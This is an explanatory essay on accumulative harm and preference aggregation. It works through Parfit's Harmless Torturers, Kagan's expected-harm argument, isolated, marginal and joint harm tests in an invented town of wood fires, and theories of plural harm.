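# Accumulative harm: when preferences that are harmless one by one do harm together

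## How harmless preferences can do harm together

Accumulative harm is harm that many people do together although no one of them does enough to cause it. City smog is the usual example. The idea comes from moral and legal philosophy, where it mostly concerns acts, such as whether a motorist does wrong by driving and whether a legislature may stop her. The same problem arises with preferences, before anyone acts. Someone who has to combine many people's preferences into one decision may find that each is harmless on its own but that satisfying all of them makes people ill.

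Economists and philosophers use the term "preference aggregation" for turning many people's preferences into one decision, ranking or policy. An election does this with votes, and a cost-benefit analysis does it by adding up gains and losses. The designers of an AI system do it when they choose one way for the system to treat all its users. In the simplest version, the utilitarian one, the aggregator puts a number on how much each preference is worth to the person who holds it, adds up the numbers, and picks the option with the highest total.

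### Why some preferences might not count

The simple version has a well-known problem. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, observed that if we only add up satisfactions, we cannot distinguish a starving man's satisfaction at a meal from his satisfaction at someone else's pain. The economist Amartya Sen made the same objection using a two-person society, in an example that Chang (2000) retells in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. In one version, the government takes money from the richer person and gives it to the poorer. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one, and the torturer enjoys it. If each person ends up with the same utility in both versions, anyone who looks only at utility has to rank the two outcomes as equal.

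The usual remedy is to give potential victims rights. Goodin thought theorists turn to rights too early, because they treat a preference as just a ranking of outcomes and never ask what lies behind it. He proposed preference laundering, which means removing some preferences or giving them less weight before adding up the total. As Chang reports the argument, this is justified because anyone who decides public questions by counting what people want has already made commitments about which kinds of wants can count.

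The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, reached a similar conclusion by asking why anyone's satisfaction should matter to anyone else. His answer was general goodwill towards other people. Goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite, so Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the utilitarian sum. Harsanyi held that a sadist remains a member of the moral community, but that the hostile part of the sadist's personality has "no claim for a hearing".

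Other utilitarians thought it unnecessary to exclude sadistic preferences. R. M. Hare replied that in any realistic case the victims lose more than the sadists gain, so counting every preference still gives the right result. Chang answers that one can always add persecutors and remove victims until the total favors persecution. For the same reason, he wants to exclude such preferences entirely rather than discount them by some factor, since a large enough group of persecutors would outweigh the discount.

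A harm test is a more mechanical filter. The aggregator works out how satisfying a preference would affect other people, and removes the preference or reduces its weight if any of them would be harmed. A sadist's preference fails because the sadist wants another person to suffer. Preferences without malice can fail too, such as a man's wish to race his car past a school. Chang cites the legal scholar Larry Alexander's distinction between preferences that are immoral in themselves and preferences that are immoral only because of what happens to others when someone acts on them. Harsanyi's list contains preferences of the first sort, whereas a harm test depends only on effects.

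A harm test also needs a definition of harm, or else every preference that clashes with another will fail it. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg treats harm as the invasion of an interest, which is something a person has a stake in, such as her health, her livelihood or the book she is writing. Wanting something badly is not enough to create an interest, so a football fan with no money on the match is not harmed when his team loses, even if he is miserable. On this account, a neighbour has a case against a chimney if it damages his lungs, but not if he merely dislikes how it looks.

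### Feinberg's cars and Parfit's torturers

Feinberg also supplied the term for the harm that such a test can miss. *Rights against Polluters* (Kernohan, 1995) gives his definition of an accumulative harm as a harm to some person that the actions of many people bring about when no single person's action is sufficient to cause it. For example, no single car emits enough exhaust to do any harm, but the emissions of many cars can build up to an unhealthy level. Each driver's preference would therefore pass a harm test that considered it alone.

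The definition requires only that no single action be *sufficient* to cause the harm. A single action could still do a very small amount of damage or none at all, and this difference matters a good deal later.

One-at-a-time testing has a precedent in a narrow reading of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which Meylan-Stevenson (2025) discusses in *Liberty, Harm, and Health*, a thesis on air pollution policy. The principle allows a state to coerce people only to prevent harm to others. On the narrow reading, the state may interfere with a person only if that person's own conduct is enough to cause harm. This reading suits courts, which mostly assign blame to individuals, but it prevents the state from regulating pollution that does damage only in combination. Kernohan therefore rewrote the principle to let a state regulate conduct that harms others either by itself or as part of an accumulative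 activity.

The most famous case in this literature comes from *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, with every victim already in mild pain at the start of each day. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's instrument a thousand times. The victim cannot notice the effect of any single turn, but after a thousand turns he is in severe pain. These torturers plainly do wrong, because each of them has put somebody through agony.

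Then the torturers reorganise. Each of the thousand torturers now presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand instruments. Each victim's switch still turns a thousand times a day, so the victims suffer as much as before. Yet none of the Harmless Torturers, as Parfit called them, makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

Whether the torturers have harmed anyone depends on whether a pain can get worse by too little for the sufferer to notice. Suppose it can, and that a full day on the machine adds an amount P to one victim's suffering. Each turn then adds P/1,000 on average, so a torturer who gives one turn to each of a thousand victims adds 1,000 × P/1,000 = P. He inflicts as much suffering as before, but spreads it across a thousand people. If instead a pain cannot get worse unless the sufferer could notice the change, no torturer harms anybody, even though a thousand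 people are in agony.

Parfit leaned towards the view that harms can be imperceptible, mainly because of an argument he made about giving thirsty men very small amounts of water. The same argument applies to the torturers. If no single turn of the dial makes the pain worse, then the pain after two turns is no worse than after one, the pain after three is no worse than after two, and so on. If "no worse than" carries over from step to step, the pain after a thousand turns is no worse than after the first. That is absurd, so one of the assumptions must be false, and Parfit rejected the claim that unnoticed changes are never changes for the worse. But he held that the torturers act wrongly whether or not imperceptible harms exist, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm people.

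The torturers are an imperfect model of harmless preferences because Harsanyi's filter would exclude their wishes as malicious. Parfit also gave examples about ordinary people. Most of us, he wrote, would think it wrong to save the cost of repairing a car's exhaust purifier if the pollution then fell heavily on one other person, but many of us would not think so if it were spread imperceptibly over a whole city. In a milder example, a commuter who adds a car to a crowded road might delay a thousand other travellers by two seconds each. No traveller would bother to complain about two seconds, but the delays add up to more than half an hour.

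### Three harm tests in a town of wood fires

"Would satisfying this preference harm someone else?" can mean at least three different things, which some notation helps to separate. Let S be a set of preferences, and let H(S) be the total harm that results when the aggregator satisfies every preference in S and no others. If no preferences are satisfied, there is no harm to count, so H(∅) = 0. S − i is the set S without preference i.

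- The isolated test asks what satisfying one preference would do if the aggregator satisfied no other. Preference i fails if H({i}) > 0.
- The marginal test asks what one preference adds, given the others that the aggregator satisfies. Preference i fails if H(S) − H(S − i) > 0.
- The joint test asks what satisfying the whole set would do. The set S fails if H(S) > 0.

In an invented town of 100 residents, each resident wants a wood fire on winter evenings. A fire is worth 5 units to the resident who lights it. The smoke from up to 60 fires blows away and hurts nobody. With more than 60 fires, the smoke settles over the town and does 1,000 units of harm in total, no matter how many more are lit. The total value of any arrangement is 5 units per fire, minus the harm.

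| Fires lit | Harm | Total value | Isolated test | Marginal test | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no fires to test | no fires to test | set passes |
| 60 | 0 | 300 | every fire passes | every fire passes | set passes |
| 61 | 1,000 | −695 | every fire passes | every fire fails | set fails |
| 100 | 1,000 | −500 | every fire passes | every fire passes | set fails |

In the bottom row, everybody gets a fire. One fire alone does no harm, so all 100 preferences pass the isolated test. Removing one fire from the 100 leaves the harm at 1,000, so they all pass the marginal test too. But the town is 500 units worse off than if nobody had lit a fire, and only the joint test detects the harm.

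Philosophers call a harm like this overdetermined, meaning that there are more contributions than are needed to cause it. It takes 61 fires to bring the smoke down, and the town has 39 more than that. In Parfit's example, two gunmen shoot the same man at the same moment, and each could point out that the man would have died even without his shot.

With exactly 61 fires, every fire fails the marginal test, because putting out any one of them would reduce the harm from 1,000 units to zero. The test therefore attributes 1,000 units to each fire, or 61,000 in total, when the actual harm is only 1,000. An aggregator that removes every failing preference ends up with no fires and a total of zero, whereas removing just one would have left 60 fires and a total of 300. With 62 fires, every fire passes again.

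The town also has a problem if it tries to cut back gradually, because each of the first 39 cuts makes it worse off. A planner who judges each cut by its own result will therefore never make the first one. Going from 100 fires to 99 takes 5 units of enjoyment from somebody and clears no smoke, so the total falls to −505. The next cut lowers it to −510. The total reaches −695 after 39 cuts, and the fortieth raises it to 300.

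The joint test gives the right result in both smoky cases, but it shows only whether a set passes or fails. The aggregator must still decide what to do when a set fails. Refusing everyone in it would again leave the town with no fires. Forty residents have to go without, and because the fires are all alike, H(S) doesn't determine which forty. Feinberg proposed sharing out permissions.

### How the harm builds up

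The wood fires case has a single sharp threshold, but not all accumulative harm does. In *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, Kahn (2023) sorts cases of uncoordinated harm into three types that roughly match the structures an aggregator has to tell apart.

In a threshold case, contributions push some quantity up, and harm appears or jumps when the quantity passes a certain level. Some pollutants behave this way. According to Meylan-Stevenson, nitrogen dioxide does damage only when separate emissions add up past a safe level. There can also be several thresholds, and Kahn treats the climate as a case with multiple tipping points. Vulliermet and Hens argue that threshold models of pollution are useful to regulators but are vague, among other faults, and real planners won't find a threshold as exact as the town's 60.

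Other harms grow gradually, as a sum of tiny effects. If every contribution adds the same small harm c, then n of them do n × c, and the isolated and marginal tests both give c for each one. Both tests can in principle detect this kind of harm, but they fail when whoever applies them rounds small amounts down to zero. Suppose that the town's 1,000 units of harm had come evenly from its 100 fires, with no threshold. Each fire would then have done 10 units of harm, perhaps a tenth of a unit to each resident, which might well be too little for anyone to notice. An aggregator that ignored unnoticeable effects would have allowed all 100 fires, even though each would have done twice as much harm as good and the best number of fires would have been zero rather than 60. The structure of the harm therefore affects both which test works and how many fires the town should allow.

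Meylan-Stevenson reports that fine particles (PM2.5) have no safe level, so every car journey puts other people at some risk. On that evidence, a single car in Feinberg's own illustration does a little harm to many people, or carries a small chance of harming them, and an isolated test with no rounding would detect it. Wood smoke is full of the same particles. A real town of wood fires would therefore be closer to the gradual structure than the invented one is, though it would also have some threshold pollutants.

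A third kind of case lies between the threshold and the gradual sum, and it is what makes the torturers difficult to judge. Perhaps small changes in the current make no difference to how bad the pain is, large changes do, and there is no exact point at which a change becomes large enough to matter. Kahn calls these insignificant difference cases and thinks gentrification may be one, since no single well-off newcomer prices the old residents out. Whether such cases exist is controversial. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that some contribution must set off a worsening, so each one carries an expected harm. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, sets out two options. One can either show that the single act does or might make a difference, or accept that it makes none and look for some other reason against it.

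The remaining structure is combination. In Kahn's compound cases, the harm appears only when enough different kinds of contribution are present together. Her example, from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, is how working-class single mothers in American cities become vulnerable to homelessness through a mixture of government rules, zoning decisions, landlords' policies, the choices of businesses and consumers, and common attitudes. In a household example, one tenant wants to pour bleach down a shared drain and another wants to use an acid descaler. Either product is fine alone, but together they give off chlorine gas.

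Here H({bleach}) and H({descaler}) are both zero, but H({bleach, descaler}) is not. Both wishes pass the isolated test. As with the 61 fires, both fail the marginal test, although refusing one of them would prevent the harm. The fires are identical, so H(S) depends only on how many there are, and a planner has just 101 cases to check, from no fires to 100. But when the harm depends on *which* preferences are combined, 100 preferences form 2^100 possible sets, about 10^30, which is too many to put through the joint test one by one. The aggregator therefore has to know something in advance about which combinations are dangerous.

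### From wrong acts to discounted preferences

Parfit and Nefsky ask about acts, such as whether a particular torturer does wrong or whether a particular driver has a reason to leave the car at home. Whether a preference should count is a different question, and some of the answers about acts do not apply to it.

One difference is who acts. Parfit says that members of a harmful group do wrong when, among other conditions, each knows the facts and believes that enough of the others will join in. A resident who would merely like a fire has not lit one, and she may not know what her neighbours want. The planner can discount her preference without accusing her of doing wrong. Her ignorance is no reason against discounting it, because what matters here is what the planner knows.

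The excuse that "it makes no difference" may be good for each resident, but it fails for a planner who decides on all 100 fires. A resident may have no control over the other 99, whereas they burn only if the planner allows them. A planner who examines each fire while holding the other 99 fixed is treating their own decisions as facts beyond their control. An aggregator makes the same mistake when it applies the marginal test to all the preferences in a set.

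Few aggregators control everything. Parfit also describes a case in which a single torturer comes to work one morning after natural causes have already put the victims in about as much pain as five hundred turns of the switch would. He presses his button once. Parfit thought that he acts wrongly, because it cannot matter morally whether a man produces bad effects jointly with other people or with nature, though he admitted that some would disagree. A planner who is responsible for only some of the town's chimneys is in a similar position. For her, some of the smoke really is background, so H(S) has to start from the smoke already in the air.

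The justification for discounting changes most. Harsanyi could exclude the sadist because goodwill gives nobody a reason to help him, but it gives every reason to help someone who wants to sit by a fire. Her preference isn't aimed at anybody, and the only objection to it is an effect that it does not have by itself. Chang's reason for total exclusion also doesn't carry over. Excluding every such preference is the safe choice for sadism, but for the fires it throws away 300 units of harmless enjoyment, because the town's best outcome satisfies 60 of these preferences. A filter that accepts or rejects each preference by its content cannot produce that outcome, since those 60 do not differ in kind from the other 40.

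## The view that each preference carries its own expected harm

With all 100 fires burning, the town is 500 units worse off than with none, yet every fire passes both the isolated test and the marginal test. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by how good or bad their outcomes are, think preferences can still be tested one at a time if the test measures *expected* harm. This is calculated by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. A fire that will probably make no difference may still have some chance of bringing the smoke down on everyone, and the test should count that chance.

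Mark Budolfson attacks this view in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) and names Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross, Allan Gibbard, Parfit and Kagan as his opponents. Kagan gives the most detailed defence in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He writes about acts, but his argument also applies to preferences when we ask what would change if the aggregator satisfied a particular preference.

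### Factories and chickens

Kagan starts with a factory owner who dumps poison into a stream, and a girl downstream dies from drinking the water. A consequentialist can easily condemn this, because the girl would have lived if the owner had acted differently. Kagan then imagines that the factory instead has a smokestack so tall that the wind scatters its toxins over a vast area, and nobody breathes in more than one molecule from that plant. One molecule more or less seems to make no difference to anyone's health. But thousands of factories do the same, and together they make many people ill. It seems each owner can still truthfully say that cleaning up his own plant would help nobody.

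Kagan thinks people usually misdescribe such cases. He sorts them into two kinds. Triggering cases have a threshold, as when catching one fish too many leaves a lake's stock unable to recover. In imperceptible-difference cases, no single act changes anything enough for anyone to feel it.

His main example of triggering is a supermarket. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than a shopper gains by eating it. A single purchase seems harmless because the butcher orders chickens by the crate instead of replacing each one as it sells. Suppose that every 25th sale leads the butcher to order 25 more. Each purchase then has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 chickens, so its expected harm is the suffering of one chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced each bird as he sold it.

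If every T sales trigger an order for T chickens, the expected harm of buying one is 1/T × T, or one chicken, so the shopper does not need to know the size of the crate. Kagan expects the numbers sold and ordered to match, at least roughly, because a butcher who ordered fewer chickens than he sold would run out, and one who ordered more would accumulate rotting meat.

Kagan then corrects a simplification by noting that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the total number of sales, not the shopper's place in the queue. If customers buy 67 chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates, as he would have for 66. Even the person who bought the 50th chicken made no difference, because the next customer would have bought the 50th instead. But if customers buy exactly 50, any one of them could have prevented the second order by not buying. The same is true of the wood fires, where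 every fire matters if there are 61 but none does if there are 62. A shopper who has no idea how many others will buy still faces a 1 in 25 chance that the total will be a multiple of 25.

Suppose that n people act, that together they do B units of harm and g units of good, and that each is equally likely to trigger the harm. The expected value of each act is then g/n − B/n, which is negative whenever the acts together do more harm than good.

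### A 1 in 100 chance of smoke

Suppose a planner is considering one resident's fire. She doesn't know how many of the other 99 will burn, so she treats every number from 0 to 99 as equally likely. The fire will bring down the smoke only if exactly 60 others are burning, which has a probability of 1 in 100. Its expected harm is therefore 1/100 × 1,000 = 10 units. The fire is worth 5 units to the resident, so the planner expects it to do the town a net harm of 5 units.

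The isolated test missed this harm because it measures the effect of one fire when there are no others. In the blog post *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2021) calls this sort of mistake the First-Increment Fallacy, which is generalising from the first step in a sequence when that step is not typical. The marginal test, applied to the full town, measures only the last step, which isn't typical either.

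The planner doesn't need to know that the threshold is at 60. If h(k) is the harm from k fires, the expected harm of one more fire is the average of the 100 steps it might turn out to be:

(1/100) × [(h(1) − h(0)) + (h(2) − h(1)) + … + (h(100) − h(99))] = (h(100) − h(0))/100 = 10

All the terms in between cancel, so the answer would still be 10 whether the smoke came down at 30 fires or at 85, in one jump or in several, or thickened evenly from the first fire onwards. Chappell made a similar point in an earlier post, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). He thinks the expected utility is much the same whether many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large ones.

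The answer depends on the probabilities. Since the smoke does 1,000 units of harm and a fire is worth 5, the planner should allow the fire if its chance of crossing the threshold is below 1 in 200. Her estimate is 1 in 100, so the answer changes if she has overestimated the chance by more than a factor of two. There may be more room for error with chickens, as Hedden (2020) notes in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating 100 chickens, a purchase is wrong even if it adds only about a hundredth of a chicken to expected production. Budolfson and Nefsky doubt that the real probabilities support the argument.

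Kagan accepts that better information can also change the verdict. He imagines the "New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption" phoning a shopper and proving to her that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. Her purchase would be the 67th and would cause no extra suffering, so Kagan does not object to it. Similarly, a resident who knows for certain that the other 99 fires will burn adds no expected harm by lighting hers.

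It can be reasonable to refuse a fire that would probably have done no harm. Parfit (1988) explains why with an example in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft. Rising water has trapped miners who are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing the first gate saves ten men if they are in one shaft and nobody if they are in the other. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine men wherever they are. The rescuers know that one of the first two gates would save ten men, but they should close the third, because it saves nine and each of the others saves five on average.

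Parfit also warned against treating very small chances as zero. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he used an estimate that one vote in a large, closely fought American state has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. With 200 million Americans affected, the expected benefit of the vote is twice the average benefit per person of electing the better candidate. Voting is therefore worthwhile if that average is more than half the burden of voting. He made the same point about a nuclear reactor with many components, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. An engineer who ignored all such chances would soon have a catastrophe, because the chances add up across components and days. An aggregator that applies one rule to a very large number of preferences would make the same mistake if it ignored each preference's small chance of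 causing harm.

### Why equal shares give the wrong answer

With 100 fires burning, each fire's equal share of the harm is 1,000/100, which is also 10 units. Kagan rejects assigning each contributor 1/n of the total because a person's share of a result doesn't measure what difference that person made. He rejects this method even though it would be simpler than using probabilities and would let him condemn every polluter.

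Parfit had already shown that counting each person's share of the lives saved can give the wrong answer. In one of his examples, 100 miners can be saved if four people stand on a platform to raise a lift. Four people are ready to do this, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people by himself. If he joins, his share is 100/5 = 20 lives, which is more than ten, so by this method he should join. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so the ten die needlessly. In another example, the mission needs him as its fourth member, and he could save 50 people elsewhere. His share of the mission is 25 lives, so by this method he should save the 50, and the 100 die.

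One can correct the shares by also counting how each person affects everyone else's share. In the first example, joining gives the fifth person a share of 20 but lowers each of the other four shares from 25 to 20, so his net contribution is zero. In the second, he gets 25 and raises three other shares from zero to 25, so his contribution is 100. These corrected figures equal the difference he makes, and they no longer add up to the total.

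For the fires, the two methods agree only in special circumstances. With 61 fires, each one's share is about 16 units, but putting one out would spare the town 1,000 units. With 100 fires, each share is 10 units, and putting one out saves nothing. In his 1988 draft, Parfit allows shares only where the average effect of an act equals its marginal effect. The planner's expected harm also came to 10, but only because she did not know how many other fires would burn. If she learned that all 99 others would burn, her estimate would drop to zero, while the share would stay at 10.

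### When nobody can feel the difference

If an act has no chance of making things worse, its expected harm is zero. Kagan admits that his argument would then fail, so the torturers are a serious problem for him. He uses a version with one victim and a thousand people, each with a switch that raises the current by an amount too small to feel. If 777 people have already flipped their switches, the 778th seems to do no harm. Kagan doesn't want to rely on unfelt increases in pain, because he thinks pain is bad because of how it feels.

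He argues instead that such a case is impossible. His reasoning resembles Parfit's argument about the turns of the dial, but it rests on the victim's own reports. The victim says he is not in pain when all the switches are off, and says he is when all thousand are on. If every setting felt exactly like the one before it, his answer could never change, so at least one step must change how the victim feels.

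The change need not be sudden. The victim might report mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred at one setting and eleven times out of a hundred at the next. He might also miss the change when he compares the two settings directly, yet notice that only one of them feels different from no current. Kagan concludes that every case of this kind is really a triggering case, whether it has a few large triggers or many tiny ones. Nefsky disputes the argument. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks Nefsky found serious shortcomings in it but did not show that its conclusion is false.

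Parfit's own defence does not require any single step to be noticeable. He thought that a pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the sufferer minds it more or wants more strongly for it to stop. People make small mistakes when they report other experiences, and he saw no reason why they could not also do so when they report how bad a pain is. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, separates how a pain feels from what the sufferer believes about it. Comparing pains felt at different times relies on memory, which cannot keep every detail. On this view, the pain does feel slightly worse, but the victim can't tell. Hedden adds that two things can differ in temperature even if a thermometer gives the same reading for both.

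Kagan and Parfit disagree about whether a harm can be imperceptible, but an aggregator can use either account. On Parfit's account, harms can be imperceptible, and each button press certainly does a little harm to each of many victims. On Kagan's, they can't, so some presses do noticeable harm, and nobody knows which.

To avoid overlooking small, scattered effects, Parfit suggested imagining a second case in which each person's act has the same total effect, but all of it falls on one victim. He called the two cases a Glover Pair, after the philosopher Jonathan Glover. Suppose again that the town's smoke thickens evenly, so that each fire does a tenth of a unit of harm to each of 100 residents. The matching case is a fire that does 10 units of harm to a single neighbour, for the sake of 5 units of enjoyment. Parfit thought the two were morally equivalent, although people find it much easier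 to object to the second.

### Two arguments that do not rely on pain reports

Two other philosophers have tried to show that small contributions matter without relying on victims' reports of what they feel. Barnett (2018), in *No Free Lunch*, imagines 10,000 thirsty travellers on a staircase, one to a step. The canteen on the bottom step holds one drop of water, the next holds two, and so on up to a full pint of 10,000 drops. The traveller at the bottom suggests that everyone else move down a step while she goes to the top, leaving the canteens where they are. If one drop never affects anyone's suffering, nobody loses and she gains a great deal, so the total suffering must fall. But each canteen still has one traveller, so if the travellers are all alike, the total suffering cannot have changed. One drop must therefore be able to affect somebody's suffering.

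Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, strengthen Barnett's argument but also suggest how his opponents could resist it. Some critics question the assumptions that such arguments make about the well-being of groups. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, avoids those assumptions by using a case with only one victim.

In Elga's case, a thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and the number of raised hands sets the level of a machine that causes discomfort. The victim cannot tell any level from the next. The "no-difference argument" concludes that anyone may raise a hand. It needs two premises:

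- No level is worse for the victim than the level just below it.
- If only the victim's well-being is at stake, an act is permissible if it leaves her no worse off however things turn out.

Suppose someone must choose between two lotteries for the victim, both decided by the same draw of a number from 1 to 1,000. The high lottery gives her the level that matches the number drawn, and the low lottery gives her one level less. According to the premises, that extra level leaves her no worse off on any draw, so it is permissible to choose the high lottery for her. Elga adds that if this is permissible, the high lottery cannot be worse for her.

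But the high lottery is plainly worse. Both lotteries give her the same 1 in 1,000 chance of each level from 1 to 999. They differ only in that the high lottery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of level 1,000, which is horrible, while the low lottery has the same chance of level 0, which causes no discomfort. This is a dominance argument, because the options match everywhere except at one point, where one is much worse. The two premises therefore cannot both be true.

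The lotteries also describe each person's choice when the number of other raised hands is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999. Keeping a hand down gives the victim the low lottery, and raising it gives her the high one. The planner's calculation for the fires has the same structure, with 100 steps instead of 1,000. Elga's argument doesn't show how much harm any particular step does, and he leaves aside the objection that the chance of making a difference is too small to matter.

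### What an aggregator would have to estimate

To use this approach, an aggregator needs to estimate which other preferences will be satisfied and what one more would add in each case. Let T be a set of other preferences that might be satisfied, p(T) its probability, and T + i the same set with preference i added. The expected harm of i is then:

Σ p(T) × [H(T + i) − H(T)]

where the sum runs over every possible T. The result is a number that the aggregator can subtract from the value of the preference. It doesn't have to exclude every preference that carries some risk, so a fire worth more than 10 units to its owner would still pass in the planner's calculation.

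If the planner applies that calculation to all 100 residents separately, though, she refuses every fire. The town's total is then zero, which is better than −500 but short of the 300 it could have had with 60 fires. It falls short because she makes the same uncertain guess each time, as if she knew nothing about her earlier decisions. She can do better by starting with no fires, considering the requests in turn, and counting those she grants. If she knows where the threshold is and will refuse any fire that crosses it, each of the first 60 fires has an expected harm of zero. The 61st would do 1,000 units of harm, so she refuses it and every later request. The town gets its best total even though she considers only one preference at a time.

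This procedure requires more information than Kagan's shopper had. If the planner knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from the first fire to the hundredth, the first fire would carry an expected harm of 10, and she would refuse it. She also has to start from zero, because if she started from 100 fires, she would never make the first cut. Finally, she needs a record of the fires she has granted, because a system that answers each resident separately without one has to estimate how many other fires it is allowing.

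## The view that sets of preferences should be judged together

Once the planner knows that 99 other fires will burn, the expected harm of the hundredth is zero, and the same is true of every other fire judged this way. Under the joint test, the planner compares all 100 fires with none, and so still counts the harm. The test relies on the idea that several acts can together harm someone even though none of them harms anyone alone.

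Parfit defended that idea in *Reasons and Persons*, claiming that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In his example, two gunmen shoot a man, and either shot alone would have killed him. On a common account of harm, an event harms a person if he would have been better off without it, so neither shot counts as harming the man. But he is dead, and Jedenheim Edling (2021), in *A new principle of plural harm*, thinks a harm needs a harmer just as an effect needs a cause. The obvious candidate for the harmer is the two shots together.

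Philosophers call this plural harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) criticise the idea in *Plural harm*, where they explain it by comparison with pearls, which can form a circle together although no single pearl does.

A case that Jedenheim Edling adapts from the philosopher Frank Jackson shows why testing each act separately is not enough. Two people each press a button, and a third person feels horrible pain. If only one of them had pressed, the pain would have been much worse, and if neither had, there would have been none. Given that one of them presses, the other reduces the victim's pain by pressing too. Both presses therefore pass the marginal test, and they also pass an expected-harm test if whoever applies it knows what the other person will do. We see the harm only when we compare two presses with none.

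In his 1988 draft, Parfit explained why it matters whether the question is about one person or several. What you do is part of my circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when I ask what *we* should do. He pictured the possible outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. The town with 100 fires is on a low peak, because anyone who puts out a single fire takes it 5 units downhill. Forty residents acting together could take it to much higher ground. A planner who decides on all the fires can do this alone.

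### Keeping innocent preferences out

Suppose one resident also wants to practise the flute. If the planner satisfies all 101 preferences, the smoke does 1,000 units of harm, and if she satisfies none, there is no harm, so the set fails the joint test. If she discounts every preference in a set that fails, she discounts the preference for practising the flute along with the preferences for fires. She could discount any preference this way by adding it to the set.

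Parfit noticed the problem and illustrated it with Fred Astaire dancing near the two gunmen. If all three had acted differently, the victim would have lived, yet Astaire has nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore held only the *smallest* group responsible, meaning the fewest people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The two gunmen are a smaller group without Astaire, so the responsible group doesn't include him.

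This rule fails when several groups tie for smallest. In one of Jedenheim Edling's cases, three people stand on a platform, and the weight of any two is enough to kill a hundred miners. Any two of the three could have saved the miners by staying off. The three possible pairs are the same size, so no group is the smallest, and Parfit's rule, taken literally, implies that nobody harmed the miners.

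Counting the members of a group also gives the wrong answer when contributions are unequal. Suppose the town has 60 fires and a factory that produces as much smoke as 40 more. Closing the factory would clear the air, and so would putting out 40 fires. But the factory is a group of one, so under a rule that picks the group with the fewest members, only the factory would be to blame.

A version that Carlson and colleagues set out before criticising it avoids both problems. A group of events harms a person if it meets two conditions:

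- The person would have been better off if none of the events in the group had happened.
- No smaller group *within* that group also has this feature.

The first condition keeps the ordinary idea that harm leaves someone worse off. The second excludes groups with members that don't contribute to the harm. A group of 40 fires and the flute does not qualify, because the 40 fires alone already meet the first condition. Ties no longer matter, since each of the tied groups can qualify.

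These conditions have an odd result for the two tenants with bleach and descaler. Leaving out either product would have prevented the gas, so each product counts as harmful on its own. The pair then does not count as harmful, because it contains a smaller group that does. Carlson and colleagues make this objection with two injections that are poisonous only when they mix, which seems to be the clearest possible case of two things doing harm together.

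In *Bad Things*, Feit defends plural harm as an extension of the ordinary account. Jedenheim Edling explains that, on Feit's theory, every combination of qualifying groups is also harmful. The bleach and the descaler then harm the tenants together, and so do all 100 fires. The flute is still excluded because it belongs to none of the combined groups.

Combining groups also creates problems. Jedenheim Edling points out that, on this theory, a man who shut his finger in a door as a child and got a parking ticket as an adult has been harmed by the door and the ticket together. An aggregator can mostly avoid such combinations by testing for one kind of harm at a time, such as smoke or noise.

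Carlson and colleagues think another case refutes Feit's theory. A man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers. Either pill alone would have cured him, but the two together also give him mild heartburn. Each pill leaves him worse off than he would have been with just the other, so under Feit's theory, the pair is harmful. Yet he is much better off than if he had taken neither. Under the matching definition of benefit, the pair is also beneficial, but the same two pills cannot both harm and benefit him overall.

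The joint test avoids this problem because it makes only one comparison. Two pills are better than none, so the pair passes. But one pill would have been better still, and a planner who stops as soon as a set passes will miss that option.

### A condition that lets a stranger back in

Jedenheim Edling thinks the conditions can also leave out someone who belongs in the group. In a case he takes from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, a poisoner tricks a man into drinking poison. The bitter taste sends the man to a soda machine, where an assassin shoots him dead before the poison works. Without the poison he would never have gone there, so removing the poisoner's act alone would have saved him. Under the conditions, the poisoner therefore counts as a harmful group of one, and the assassin belongs to no harmful group.

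To include the assassin again, Jedenheim Edling replaces the second condition. The new one requires that the victim would have been no better off if only one event in the group had happened, whichever one it was. The shot meets this condition because it would have killed the man even if nobody had poisoned him. A group of 40 fires meets it too, because if only one of the 40 burns, 61 fires are alight in the town and the smoke still comes down. A group of 40 fires plus the flute fails, because if only the flute is played, 60 fires are alight and the air is clear.

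However, the new condition also counts an innocent person as part of a group that does harm. Carlson and colleagues imagine a man lying frozen at −30 degrees after somebody has shot him dead. Another person then warms the corpse by one degree. A corpse can be warmed only if the man is already dead, so if the warming had happened without that particular shot, he would have died from some other cause and been no better off. The condition therefore implies that the person who warmed the corpse and the gunman belong to a group that harmed the man.

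Carlson and colleagues conclude that we can't determine who took part in a harm just by comparing what happened with what would have happened. We also need to know how each event affected the victim. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the Worth of Mere Participation*, had suggested identifying members by the process each act starts. Each gunman starts a process that will kill the victim unless something else kills him first. Astaire's dancing and warming a corpse don't start such a process.

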